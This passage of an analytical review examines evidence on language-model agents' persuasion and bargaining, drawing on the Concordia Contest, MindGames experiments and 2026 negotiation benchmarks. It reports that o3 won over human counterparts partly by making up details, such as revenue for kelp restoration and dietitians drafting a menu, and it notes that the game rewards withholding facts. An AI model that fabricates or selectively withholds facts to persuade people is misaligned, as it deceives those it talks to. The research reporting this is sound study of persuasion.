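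| State Formation | The elders of two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance and have to satisfy influential villagers | Persuasion, negotiation |

The persuasion tag marks environments in which agents have to convince others through reasoned dialogue. Teams may not have prepared specifically for this, because the call for entries, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, did not mention persuasion. Its examples of the skills being tested were promise-keeping, negotiation, reciprocity, reputation, partner choice, compromise and sanctioning.

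Teams spent about two months practising on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final agents on 14 scenarios that no team had seen. These used the same five environments but changed the time, the place, the number of characters and the counterparts.

Each scenario ran in one of two modes. In resident mode, copies of the submitted agent played most of the characters, and the organisers' own background agents played the rest. In visitor mode, background agents played most of the characters, so the submitted agent had to adapt to unfamiliar agents. The background agents followed strategies such as naive altruism, stubbornness, or cooperating only if others did. Most groups of background agents offered an opportunity to cooperate, but the organisers included some that did not, to test whether the submitted agents would notice.

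A reward model, also based on a language model, converted the outcome of each story into points. Because the environments used different scales, the organisers normalised the points for each scenario:

normalised score = (points − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

For the seller of the van, whose worst result is no gain and whose best is a price of 100, this is her share of the surplus. The organisers ranked all the agents by Elo rating, then ran a final among the top five and a preset baseline agent called the rational agent.

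### What the organisers found

The average normalised score was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Agents averaged close to 0.9 in one scenario and got more than half of the possible points in several others, but they did relatively poorly in most.

The organisers compared the scaffolds with the rational-agent baseline using a regression that accounted for differences in scenario difficulty. Only five agents scored clearly higher than the baseline, and most did about as well or significantly worse. In March 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* had reported that 15 submissions beat the best baseline. The two counts are compatible, because an agent can finish above the baseline by a margin small enough to be luck.

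A second regression estimated how much each tag lowered the score. It gives every scenario a 1 for each tag it carries and a 0 for each tag it lacks. In simplified form, it then predicts an agent's average score m from

log(m / (1 − m)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈

where the x's are those ones and zeros, α sets the score without any tags, and each β is the effect of one tag. The logarithm keeps the predicted score between 0 and 1. If an agent would score 0.50 without a tag and the tag's β is −0.6, its expected score with the tag is 0.35.

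The model is a beta regression because it uses the beta distribution, which suits scores between 0 and 1, to describe how results scatter around the prediction. It is hierarchical because each agent has its own β for each tag, and these values are assumed to cluster around an average for all agents. An agent with erratic results therefore gets an estimate closer to that average. The effects of different tags can also be correlated, since an agent that does worse under one demand may also do worse under another.

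The persuasion tag lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 points out of 100, as did the tags for convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination. The regression therefore does not show that persuasion was a special weakness.

The evidence specific to persuasion comes from a different method, measurement layouts, which infers an agent's abilities from the tasks it succeeds and fails at. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with the example of an agent that has to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. To succeed, the agent must understand that the reward still exists, remember where it is and find a way there. One failure is not enough to tell which ability the agent lacked, but if it does well on other tasks that require memory and navigation,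 it probably did not understand that hidden things still exist.

Four of the contest's organisers had already applied the method to an earlier contest called Melting Pot. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the formula in *Beyond the high score*. An agent has an ability between 0 and 1 for each demand, and a base chance, which applies wherever a demand is absent. The expected score is the product of these numbers:

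expected score = product, over all demands, of (ability if the demand is present, base chance if it is absent)

Suppose there are only two demands, persuasion and negotiation, and an agent has a persuasion ability of 0.5, a negotiation ability of 0.7 and a base chance of 0.8 that replaces the ability when a demand is absent. It should score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in a scenario with neither demand, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 if only persuasion is present, and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 if both are. Because the values are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. In practice only the scores are known, so a program finds the range of abilities that would make the observed scores likely.

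The Concordia analysis also has a base chance and appears to use the same formula. It treats the tags, each environment, and the role of resident or visitor as demands. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues found that persuasion was the main ability separating the best agents from the rational agent, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Together, these results are better evidence that agents lack persuasive skill than the low average alone. The organisers chose the tags before they saw any scores, so they could not have fitted the tags to the results. The 25 teams tried very different ideas, so one team's bad design cannot explain a drop across the whole field. Persuasion also appears in both analyses. Scores are generally lower when a scenario demands it, and the best agents are better at it. If the tag measures what its name suggests, most agents lacked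 persuasive skill, and the better scaffolds succeeded largely by supplying some.

### What the persuasion tag compares

The contest used neither belief probes nor baseline runs. All the evidence about persuasion comes from comparing scores in scenarios with and without the tag.

All of the five environments except Haggling have the persuasion tag. If each scenario has the tags of its environment, a negative effect of persuasion may only mean that agents did worse in the other four environments than in Haggling, which could happen for many reasons. A merchant in Haggling negotiates a price with a few others, and the bargain is complete once somebody accepts an offer. A striking worker needs several colleagues to act together over several days, while the game master keeps track of wages, promises and a hostile boss. A small model could easily lose track of events in the longer story without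 being any worse at making an argument.

Haggling also involves persuasion. In one transcript, a merchant called Maeve concedes that her apples are bruised but argues that they are still good to eat and would make a delicious pie. She says she paid two coins apiece for them, asks for one and a half, and comes down to one and a quarter after the buyer offers one. (An LLM judge praised her flexibility and described the result as a pragmatic agreement, although by her own account she was selling at a loss.) All five environments in the comparison therefore involve persuasion.

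Using all the tags together does not solve the problem, because the regression has to estimate eight tag effects and a starting level from only five environments. For example, Haggling and State Formation both carry the negotiation tag, but Haggling also carries calculation and State Formation also carries persuasion. If agents score 15 points lower in State Formation, persuasion might lower their scores by 15 points while calculation has no effect, or calculation might raise their scores by 15 points while persuasion has no effect. Both explanations fit these two environments equally well, and the other three don't settle the matter because each carries further tags whose effects are also unknown. The regression still produces an answer, but it depends partly on prior assumptions about how large the effects are likely to be.

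The analysis may have used more detailed tags than the published list. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues describe tagging environments, but one result fits poorly with that. In the published list, coordination, hidden information and social networks all apply to Pub Coordination and to no other environment, so the scores would give no reason to estimate different effects for them. Yet of these three, only coordination is among the five tags that the paper names as lowering scores by 10 to 20 points. Either the paper named only some of the tags with large effects, or the tags varied between scenarios within an environment. If the tags varied, the comparison would involve more than Haggling and would be somewhat more informative.

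Even then, there were only 14 scenarios for eight tags. Running an agent many times in the same scenario adds little information about the tags, because every run shares whatever else makes that scenario hard. For the same reason, the small standard error of the average score shows how precisely the organisers measured performance on these 14 scenarios, not how agents would do on others. Their comparison with the rational agent allowed for differences in difficulty between scenarios. When describing the tag regression, they mention differences between agents but no allowance for differences between scenarios. If they made none, the regression would make the effects of the tags look more certain than they are.

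### Other reasons for a low score

An agent can do well in several of these environments without persuading anyone. Friends in Pub Coordination have to end up in the same place, which they can do by giving in as soon as somebody suggests a pub. In the strike, a worker who joins when asked contributes as much as one who talked a colleague into joining. Doing well without persuasion is even easier in resident mode, because most of the characters run the same scaffold. A change that makes an agent more agreeable also makes most of its counterparts more agreeable, so their joint results may improve even if their arguments do not.

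An agent may also argue well and still score badly because its counterpart follows a stubborn strategy, in which case no available message would have done better. Or it may persuade a counterpart that then fails to do what it agreed to. In the organisers' survey, teams reported mismatches between what agents said and what they did among their most common difficulties. With a model this small, a worker might promise to strike and then go to work the next morning without having decided against striking.

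The scale can make performance look worse than it is. When two copies of an agent bargain over the van, one gets the share of the surplus that the other gives up, so their average normalised score cannot exceed 0.5 however well they argue. A score of 0.426 would then be 85 percent of the maximum. Likewise, a worker may earn most by staying on the job while everyone else strikes, but the workers cannot all do that. Agents got close to 0.9 in one scenario, so this limit did not apply everywhere. But where one party's best result comes at another's expense, the gap between the average score and 1 does not measure a lack of skill.

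### What the inferred ability means

The model infers persuasion ability from the same scores and tags, without any information about what anyone said. In the example with two demands, adding persuasion to a scenario lowered the expected score from 0.64 to 0.40. The ratio of those scores, 0.625, is the persuasion ability divided by the base chance. So the ability reflects how much an agent's score changes when the tag is present. If tagged scenarios are harder because they are longer, the model will still attribute the drop to low persuasion ability.

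Adding the environments as demands also makes it hard to separate persuasion ability from ability in particular environments. If the tags follow the published list, persuasion is present in every scenario outside Haggling. In each of those scenarios, the formula multiplies the persuasion ability by the ability for that environment. Raising the persuasion ability by a tenth and dividing the four environment abilities by 1.1 would give exactly the same predicted scores, so the data cannot show which version is right. An agent that did better than the rational agent across these four environments, for whatever reason, is therefore likely to get a higher persuasion ability. The four make up most of the contest, so it is not surprising that the best agents rate highly on persuasion.

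*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), a later application of measurement layouts, acknowledges a similar limit. With results from only one agent, its model cannot separate the agent's strength in an ability from how much the tasks depend on that ability.

The organisers kept only tags whose presence went with lower scores, so that each one would mark a difficulty. This is reasonable for a method that assumes demands make tasks harder, but it means the ability profiles cannot be evidence that cooperative demands lower scores, because the organisers had removed any tag that did not. They also reported profiles only for agents for which the model explained at least 35 percent of the variation in held-out scores.

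The organisers point out that the tags, environments and roles together predicted scores better than a constant guess for most agents. These labels therefore contain useful information, but the tags could still be misnamed, since knowing which environment an agent was in would improve the prediction whatever the tags were called. For some agents, all the models predicted worse than the constant guess.

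The Melting Pot analysis shows how arbitrary the names of abilities can be. In that contest, agents trained by trial and error moved around simple two-dimensional worlds, and the tags for partner choice, time pressure and ostracism applied to exactly the same scenarios. Tešić and colleagues kept time pressure and dropped the other two as duplicates, so they reported an ability to deal with time pressure, but they could just as well have called it an ability to choose partners. The top entries had higher base chances, meaning they did best where the cooperative demands were absent, while some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues concluded that the leading teams may have profited from scenarios that did not reward cooperation. An entry can therefore rank high in such a contest and still be weak at the skill the contest is about.

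The teams' descriptions of their agents also give little reason to think that persuasion decided the contest. The eventual winner inferred what common ground the other agents shared and considered its own expected profit. The third-placed agent rated each possible action's potential loss from 0 to 10 and chose the action with the smallest expected loss. By contrast, an agent that combined the negotiation writer Chris Voss's techniques with a system for tracking reputations came 14th in the evaluation phase, two places above the rational agent. Better judgement about what to do may well have helped more than better arguments. However, the descriptions are brief and come from the agents' designers, and understanding what others wanted could also have made the winner more convincing.

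### How stable the rankings were

If persuasive skill is a lasting property of an agent, the best persuaders should still do well against new counterparts. The final partly tested this by pitting the top agents against one another. The organisers also recalculated the rankings with several voting rules, which treat results as votes for one agent over another. In the table, tied agents share the better rank.

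| Agent | Evaluation phase, Elo | Evaluation phase, four other methods | Final, Elo | Final, three voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1st | 1st to 2nd | 6th | 4th |
| fluffyagent | 2nd | 1st to 5th | 2nd | 2nd |
| super_agent | 3rd | 1st to 6th | 4th | 5th |
| cgcal | 4th | 2nd to 13th | 1st | 1st |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5th | 4th to 6th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Rational agent | 16th | 14th to 16th | 5th | 6th |

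Megamind led the evaluation phase but came last of six in the final by Elo, behind even the rational agent. It ranked fourth under the voting rules. The winner, cgcal, had ranked fourth in the evaluation phase by Elo and 13th by one of the other methods.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues write that the top three agents were the strongest under every ranking method. This is true of the final, where the first three places are the same under every method. But in the evaluation phase, the agent ranked second by Elo came fifth under one voting rule, and the agent ranked third came sixth under another.

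Some of this movement is unsurprising because the leading agents were close in the evaluation phase. Only 24 Elo points separated Megamind from cgcal, which corresponds to expected head-to-head scores of 0.53 and 0.47. In the final, cgcal was 128 points ahead, for an expected score of 0.68. Megamind's scaffold chose among several "expert" personalities according to what had happened so far, which may have worked better against the organisers' background agents than against other finalists. Chance may also have played a large part. A high rank in the evaluation phase did not guarantee success against the strongest opponents.

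### One small model and fourteen scenarios

Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the evaluation. The organisers suggest that these agents may have been fitted too closely to the practice scenarios, and that the low scores need not reflect a basic limit on how well language models can cooperate. Similarly, an agent that could persuade its counterparts in the practice scenarios but not in the evaluation would have some persuasive skill that did not carry over to new situations.

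The scenarios are all text-only and cover only a small part of the situations that agents may meet. The language model sometimes produced output unrelated to the task. LLM judges that compared the agents' logs with their code also found agents that became distracted, made selfish choices or lost track of their goals, and the organisers attribute many of these failures to the underlying model. An agent that loses track of its goal will do badly in any scenario that depends on talking, but it may be quite persuasive while it remembers the goal. Some teams complained that the organisers changed the evaluation model during the contest, which disrupted their comparisons with earlier results.

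The organisers reported results for a single model because computing power was limited. Since all the agents relied on Gemma, comparisons within the contest cannot separate this model's weaknesses from those of language-model agents in general. The model's small size also affected the agents being persuaded. In resident mode, most of the counterparts were copies of the submitted agent and shared its limitations, so they may have failed to follow a good argument.

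No one appears to have published a rerun of the contest with a stronger model. A rerun would be fairly easy because the scenarios and submitted agents are public and the scaffolds are separate from the model. In visitor mode, researchers could give a stronger model first to the submitted agent alone and then to its counterparts alone, with belief probes before and after each conversation. If scores rose mainly when the counterparts improved, the low scores of 2024 would have been due more to the listeners than to the persuaders.

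## The case that agents do not plan around what the other side knows and wants

An agent can argue fluently and still persuade badly if it makes the wrong argument. A van seller, for example, might praise the van's fuel consumption to a buyer who mainly wants to know whether a wheelchair fits in the back. If she first asked what he needed the van for, one fact about the rear door might persuade him. According to this explanation, agents have good arguments but don't find out which ones would persuade their counterpart.

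Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others do in terms of what they believe and want. Psychologists often test it with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and somebody moves it to a box while she is away. Language models can often predict that Sally will look in the basket. But anyone can get this right by assuming that people look for things where they left them, without considering Sally's beliefs. A persuader also has to work out which change in the counterpart's beliefs would change its decision, and then bring that change about. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability planning theory of mind and tests it with a game called MindGames.

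### The game

A persuader and a counterpart exchange messages about three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three attributes, so there are nine facts about the proposals' effects. The persuader knows all nine and wants the counterpart to choose one particular proposal. The counterpart knows only five and has its own likes and dislikes.

A program generated the games so that each poses the same difficulty. The counterpart starts out preferring a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. Two of the four facts it lacks, taken together, make it switch to the persuader's proposal. If it learns all four, it chooses the remaining proposal.

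In Moore and colleagues' worked example, the proposals concern AI policy, and the attributes are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader wants Proposal A. The counterpart likes all three attributes and initially prefers C. It doesn't know that A and B would both speed up development, that B would also raise public trust, or that C would reduce safety. If each proposal gains a point for every effect the counterpart likes and loses one for every effect it dislikes, the rules of the game imply that C starts exactly one point ahead of A and B.

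| What the persuader reveals | A | B | C | Counterpart chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In the second row, A and C are tied, and the counterpart keeps the one it preferred first, so praising A is not enough. If the persuader told the whole truth, the counterpart would choose B. The persuader therefore has to leave out B's advantages, which is the borderline case between persuasion and deception. The parties' motives are mixed because, given all the facts, the counterpart does better with A than with C, but best with B.

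The game has two versions. In the revealed condition, the persuader sees what the counterpart likes and which facts it already has, so it can win with a single well-chosen message. In the hidden condition, the persuader sees neither. To win more often than chance, it has to question the counterpart, work out from the answers which two facts to disclose, and withhold the rest.

### Playing against a rational bot

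In the first experiment, the counterpart was a program that always chose the proposal with the highest score on the facts it had. It treated every fact the persuader disclosed as true, so the suspicion that weakens unverifiable claims played no part. It answered questions about its knowledge and preferences truthfully but gave no information unless asked. GPT-4o read each message to decide whether it disclosed a fact or asked a question, and the program then sent a stock reply. Flattery and appeals to authority had no effect on the program.

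The persuader was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. Moore and colleagues compared it with 124 people who had played the game for an earlier paper. Each row of the table covers about 200 games.

| Persuader | Condition | Games won | Questions per game | Disclosures per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Hidden | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| o3 | Revealed | 65% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| People | Hidden | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
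| People | Revealed | 22% | 3.4 | 2.4 |

To see how often a persuader would win by luck, suppose it draws n times at random from the nine facts and reveals whatever it draws. It wins if it reveals both of the useful facts and neither of the two harmful ones. The probability of this is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of including both useful ones given that. The product is highest when n is 6, at 7.5 percent. The researchers used a higher baseline of 10 percent. o3's 6 percent in the hidden condition is no better than chance by either figure.

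In the revealed condition, where o3 was told what the counterpart liked and knew, it succeeded 65 percent of the time, about three times as often as people did. It could usually work out what to reveal and what to hold back, which rules out several explanations for its failure when it had to find out the counterpart's likes and knowledge first.

In the hidden condition, o3 asked fewer questions than people did, but the bigger difference was that it made twice as many disclosures. The order of disclosures and questions also matters. In one sample game, o3 spent its first three messages recommending Proposal A because it would speed up development and raise public trust. Only in its fourth message did it ask how the bot felt about these effects. The bot disliked both, so o3 had already given it two reasons to reject A. o3 then argued that A's effect on safety was much larger than the others,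 but the game doesn't specify effect sizes, and the bot ignored the claim.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, found the same pattern in o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts on average, while people disclosed 0.5. It won 78 percent of games in the revealed condition, but in the hidden condition its win rate was 11 percentage points lower than people's. People's success in the hidden condition rose from zero after one message to 20 percent after three and 29 percent after eight, while the models won about as often with one message as with eight.

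Models also say too much outside this game. *SNEAK* (2026) tested whether models could write a message that informs an ally without giving much away to an adversary. The messages most useful to the ally often revealed a lot to the adversary too.

The human results are harder to interpret. If people won by working out what the counterpart knew and wanted, they should have won more often when they were given this information. They won slightly less often, although the difference could be due to chance. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may use the same approach in both conditions, since they kept asking questions whose answers were already on the screen. Some may also have been overwhelmed, because the game requires keeping track of up to 17 pieces of information. Some players won every game they played and others won none. The 29 percent win rate therefore shows that some people can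 plan this way, but the average person in the experiment also failed most of the time.

### Whether the model cannot ask or just does not

A persuader that cannot model other minds should fail even when reminded to ask questions. In their earlier paper, Moore and colleagues tried four changes to the hidden condition, each with 20 games per model. One hinted that the persuader might want to ask about preferences. Another described the counterpart as an automated system and avoided words like "think" and "believe". With all four changes, o1-preview more often asked about everything relevant, but they report gains in success from only two.

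When the prompt included a transcript of a successful game, o1-preview won 60 percent of its games, up from about 20 percent. When it had to choose explicitly on each turn between disclosing a fact and asking a question, it won 80 percent, about as often as in the revealed condition. With 20 games in each condition, the 95 percent ranges are wide (roughly 39 to 78 percent and 58 to 92 percent), but both are well above its usual result. So o1-preview could gather answers over several turns and use them, but it mostly didn't start asking questions in an ordinary conversation.

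This didn't hold for every model. DeepSeek-R1 improved only when it had to choose between asking and disclosing. GPT-4o and two Llama models asked more questions in all the variants but won no more often. They had also won at most 20 percent of games in the revealed condition, so they apparently couldn't use the answers even when they had them. It is a reasonable guess that o3 would improve as much as o1-preview, because their results were so similar, but nobody has published the same variants for o3.

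Moore and colleagues describe o3's theory of mind as associative: it links visible cues to arguments that tend to work, without a model of how beliefs and wants cause decisions. They acknowledge that the results don't establish this. The hidden condition also takes more steps than the revealed one, so o3 might be poor at planning over several turns, whether or not another mind is involved. Researchers could test this with a version in which the persuader gets the missing information by querying a database. If o3 failed there too, its problem would be gathering information in general.

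The bot may also be an unusually difficult partner for a language model. Models learn from text written by people, who volunteer what they care about in conversation, but the bot reveals little unless asked. When a message contains neither a fact nor a question, the bot replies that it will answer questions about its knowledge and preferences. But a persuader that keeps disclosing facts gets only an acknowledgement, so the models that most needed this prompt to ask questions were the least likely to see it. People faced the same bot and won nearly five times as often as o3, so the lack of cues doesn't fully explain o3's results, though it may have hurt o3 more than it hurt people.

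Errors in reading messages probably matter less. In a check of 74 messages, a human reader saw a disclosure in 34, and GPT-4o missed 8 of those, so some persuaders may have stated a winning fact that the bot didn't register. But GPT-4o read the messages in both conditions, and o3 still won 65 percent of the revealed games.

### People as counterparts

The second experiment replaced the bot with people. Moore and colleagues assigned each person likes and dislikes, showed them the same partial facts, and paid a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third experiment, the counterparts used their own values, which the researchers estimated beforehand from a survey, so a persuader could also win by changing what the counterpart cared about. The table shows how often the counterpart chose the persuader's proposal.

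| Experiment and condition | o3 | Human persuaders | Games (o3, human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned values, hidden | 51% | 34% | 43, 44 |
| Assigned values, revealed | 66% | 35% | 35, 62 |
| Own values, hidden | 43% | 37% | 23, 57 |
| Own values, revealed | 94% | 54% | 18, 48 |

In hidden games, o3 won 6 percent against the rational bot and about half against people with assigned values, whom it asked only 0.4 questions per game. It had not become better at finding the two decisive facts. The researchers calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the facts raised in each conversation with a person. In the hidden condition, o3 would have persuaded the bot 2 percent of the time.

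This is the main evidence that persuading someone and modelling their mind are separate abilities. If o3 could persuade people only by working out what they knew and wanted, it should have failed with them as it did with the bot. But o3 may still have been capable of such planning. Human persuaders' conversations with other people would also have won over the bot only 2 percent of the time, although people won 29 percent of their games against the bot itself. They evidently could plan around a counterpart but didn't when an easier approach worked.

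Some of that easier success came from ties. In the worked example, a counterpart who hears only that A speeds up development rates A and C equally. The bot keeps C, but a person may switch to A because they lose nothing by it and the other player wants it. One fact can therefore be enough to persuade an obliging person when the bot would need two. With assigned values, the bot would have made the same choice as the person in 61 percent of games, and in another 20 percent they would have differed only between proposals that looked equally good. In the remaining 19 percent, the person's choice was better for them than the bot's would have been, so the counterparts were not simply making mistakes that o3 exploited.

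People also volunteered information that the bot would have withheld, such as which benefit they were hoping for. This made the hidden condition more like the revealed one, where o3 already did well. But this can't explain most of o3's success with people, because if o3 had used that information to pick the right facts, those facts would have convinced the bot too.

Another possible reason, seen in the sample conversations, is that o3 made things up. The game showed persuaders only whether each proposal would raise, lower or not change each attribute. Discussing ocean energy, o3 told one counterpart that 2 percent of a project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral, and that crews would work outside spawning seasons. Discussing school lunches, it told another that dietitians had helped draft its preferred menu. When counterparts asked for more detail, it supplied more. Such details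 were useless against the bot, which recognised only the nine facts. The success rates include these conversations as persuasion, although they involved deception.

Message length is a less likely explanation. Messages from o3 averaged about 250 characters, compared with 80 to 100 for those from human persuaders. But when values were assigned, longer messages were associated with lower success after controlling for who was writing and how many facts they disclosed.

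The size of o3's advantage over people is uncertain. Its 17-point lead in the hidden condition with assigned values has a margin of error of about 20 points, and its 6-point lead with counterparts' own values could easily be due to chance. The leads in the revealed conditions are clearer, although the 94 percent comes from 17 wins in 18 games. The researchers planned 200 games per condition, cut this to 100 because so many participants dropped out, and ended up with far fewer.

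Most of the loss came from exclusions. In the second experiment, the researchers discarded 182 of 366 completed games because the counterpart's choice before the conversation didn't fit the assigned values. In the third, they discarded 224 of 370, including about three quarters of o3's games and half of the human persuaders'. The exclusions depended on choices made before any message, so the rule itself should not favour either kind of persuader, but the remaining group is small and perhaps unusually attentive. When all completed games are kept, o3's lead in the hidden conditions is somewhat clearer, and with counterparts' own values it stays significant after correction for the number of tests. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that o3 persuades people at least as well as other people do.

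A persuader that succeeds without asking might still succeed more often if it asked. The difference between o3's results with the information revealed and with it hidden roughly indicates how much the missing information would have helped. That difference was 15 points with assigned values, which could be chance, and 51 points with counterparts' own values. The 51-point estimate depends on the exclusions and is no longer significant when the researchers keep all the completed games.

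### What newer models have changed

Nobody appears to have published MindGames results for a model newer than o3. Tests on related tasks give conflicting results, partly because each covers only some of what the hidden condition requires.

Agents no longer seem to be held back by difficulty planning several steps ahead to change a belief. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models control over characters and objects in a simulated building and told them what each character should end up believing. For example, a model could make a character believe wrongly that a clock was in the lobby by letting him see it there, sending him out and then moving it. Some goals concerned one character's beliefs about what another believed. On goals that included a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded 80 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48 percent,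 Claude Opus 4.1 36 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 percent. Human participants fell between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. But the characters went wherever the model sent them and believed whatever they saw, so the models had no need to ask what they knew or wanted.

Models have improved less clearly at inferring what an opponent thinks from what it does. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found that GPT-5 adjusted its reasoning to more and less sophisticated opponents at rock-paper-scissors and did better than people. It did about as well as people in another game, where an employee decides whether to shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. Older models earned much more in that game when the prompt told them to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff, for instance, rose from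 18.5 to 27.8, about the human level. This resembles the effect of making o1-preview choose between asking and disclosing, since in both cases the model had an ability it didn't use unprompted.

The closest parallel to the hidden and revealed conditions in a 2026 model is a hide-and-seek experiment. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had GPT-5.4 play against programs whose beliefs about its next move they could calculate exactly. When they told GPT-5.4 what the opponent believed, its agreement with the best available move rose from 67 to 96 percent, though over only 54 decisions. When it had to estimate those beliefs from the history of play, its estimates were less accurate than if it had always answered one half. A much newer model was therefore still better at using information about another party than at inferring it. But the players' interests were completely opposed,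 and GPT-5.4 couldn't ask its opponent anything.

Models can ask people about what they know and want when instructed to. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. After each pair agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed both sides in private and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted 87 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 dates from the same week as o3, so o3's results are unlikely to be explained by models of that period being unable to interview. The interviewer had an easier task, since it was instructed to invite each party to share background information, and the parties had little reason to hide anything from a neutral helper once they had a deal. An agent that bargains for one side gets no such instruction unless the designer of its scaffold adds one. The winner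 of the Concordia Contest did this in part, by having its agent infer common ground.

Even when a model knows what the other side wants, it may not use that knowledge well in a longer negotiation. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B bargain over ten terms of a car sale and sometimes told one side what mattered most to the other. The model's written reasoning showed that it understood these priorities early and mostly correctly. Yet when only the seller had the information, the buyer's result improved by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the seller's fell by 0.044, which could be chance. The informed seller tended to concede what the buyer wanted without demanding anything in return. Requiring both sides to name a concession and a matching demand before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient. Similarly,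 *ToMAS* (2026) cites tests of joint physical tasks in which leading models could report a partner's beliefs but failed all of the hardest cases that required acting on them.

In MindGames, o3 used the same kind of information well, but there a single message could decide the outcome and the arithmetic had one right answer. In the car sale, the seller had to decide what each concession was worth and hold out for it over many turns. An agent that learned to ask better questions might therefore win more often at MindGames and still sell the car for too little.

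## The case that current agents already bargain well

o3 did no better than chance in the hidden version of MindGames, yet it got the best prices of five language models in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations. A model can apparently strike good bargains without asking what the other side wants. Other studies from 2026 found that newer models close almost every deal worth making, and that GPT-5 bargains about as well as trained people. On this view, the Concordia Contest measured the limits of the small 2024 model that every team had to use, and newer models no longer have those limits.

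### Against business students

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had MBA students at an American business school negotiate with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In the first exercise, the student was selling a property to GPT-5, and they negotiated only the price, over up to six rounds of messages. In half of the 68 sessions in the main analysis, GPT-5 had a scaffold that tracked what the student seemed to want and set goals for each round. On average, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus. It did significantly better than the students both with the scaffold and without it, and the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

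The second exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with several terms. Zhu and colleagues assigned the roles of recruiter and candidate at random, always gave GPT-5 the scaffold, and taught the students beforehand how to trade concessions across terms. Over 40 sessions, the students took 53.8 percent of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2 percent, a difference that could also be due to chance.

GPT-5's 60.3 percent share in the property sale is weaker evidence of bargaining skill than it looks, because the students always sold and GPT-5 always bought. A model's results can depend on its role. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) had six models haggle with one another and found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but clearly weaker as a buyer. To know how much of GPT-5's share came from its role, we would have to see two students negotiate the same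 sale.

Zhu and colleagues did have students negotiate with each other, but over a different job offer. They compared 23 pairs of students with pairs made up of two copies of the same model, measuring each pair's joint gain as a percentage of the highest possible.

| Pair | Joint gain without the scaffold | Joint gain with the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | 87.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
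| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

GPT-5 did significantly better than the students with or without the scaffold. Without it, the last three models did significantly worse than the students, but with it they did about as well. A model's age explains only some of this difference, since Claude Opus 4.5 is newer than GPT-5 and did much worse without the scaffold.

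Better arithmetic may account for part of the progress. GPT-5.2 got its calculations right every time, GPT-5 99.6 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 only 5.4 percent of the time. An agent that can't work out what a deal is worth to it will make bad trades however well it argues. But Grok-3's joint gains were close to the students' even though its calculations were right only 15.3 percent of the time.

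Zhu and colleagues also ranked 13 models against one another, using shares of the surplus instead of wins and losses. Their statistical model predicts

expected share of A = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill of A − skill of B + first-speaker effect + role effect))

and finds the skills that best fit all the negotiations at once. A skill lead of 0.5 gives an expected share of 62 percent if the other two effects are zero. This avoids two problems with Elo ratings, since a narrow win no longer counts as much as a wide one and the advantage of a good role does not count as skill. Without scaffolds, GPT-5 clearly led at haggling over price, whereas the leading models were too close to separate when there were several terms. These rankings describe a selected group. From a starting pool of 326 models, the researchers kept only those that could complete a deal over several terms and would reliably walk away when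 no deal was worth making.

### Selling by lowering the price

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran the tournament that o3 won and reported it in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Each of the five models, all from 2025, bought from and sold to every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon. For 400 of the products, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so both could gain from a sale. The seller posted an asking price, and the two then took turns for up to ten rounds, using one tool to make binding offers and another to send messages.

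For those 400 products, the table shows each model's share of the surplus in the deals it closed and, in brackets, its average share when failed negotiations count as zero.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
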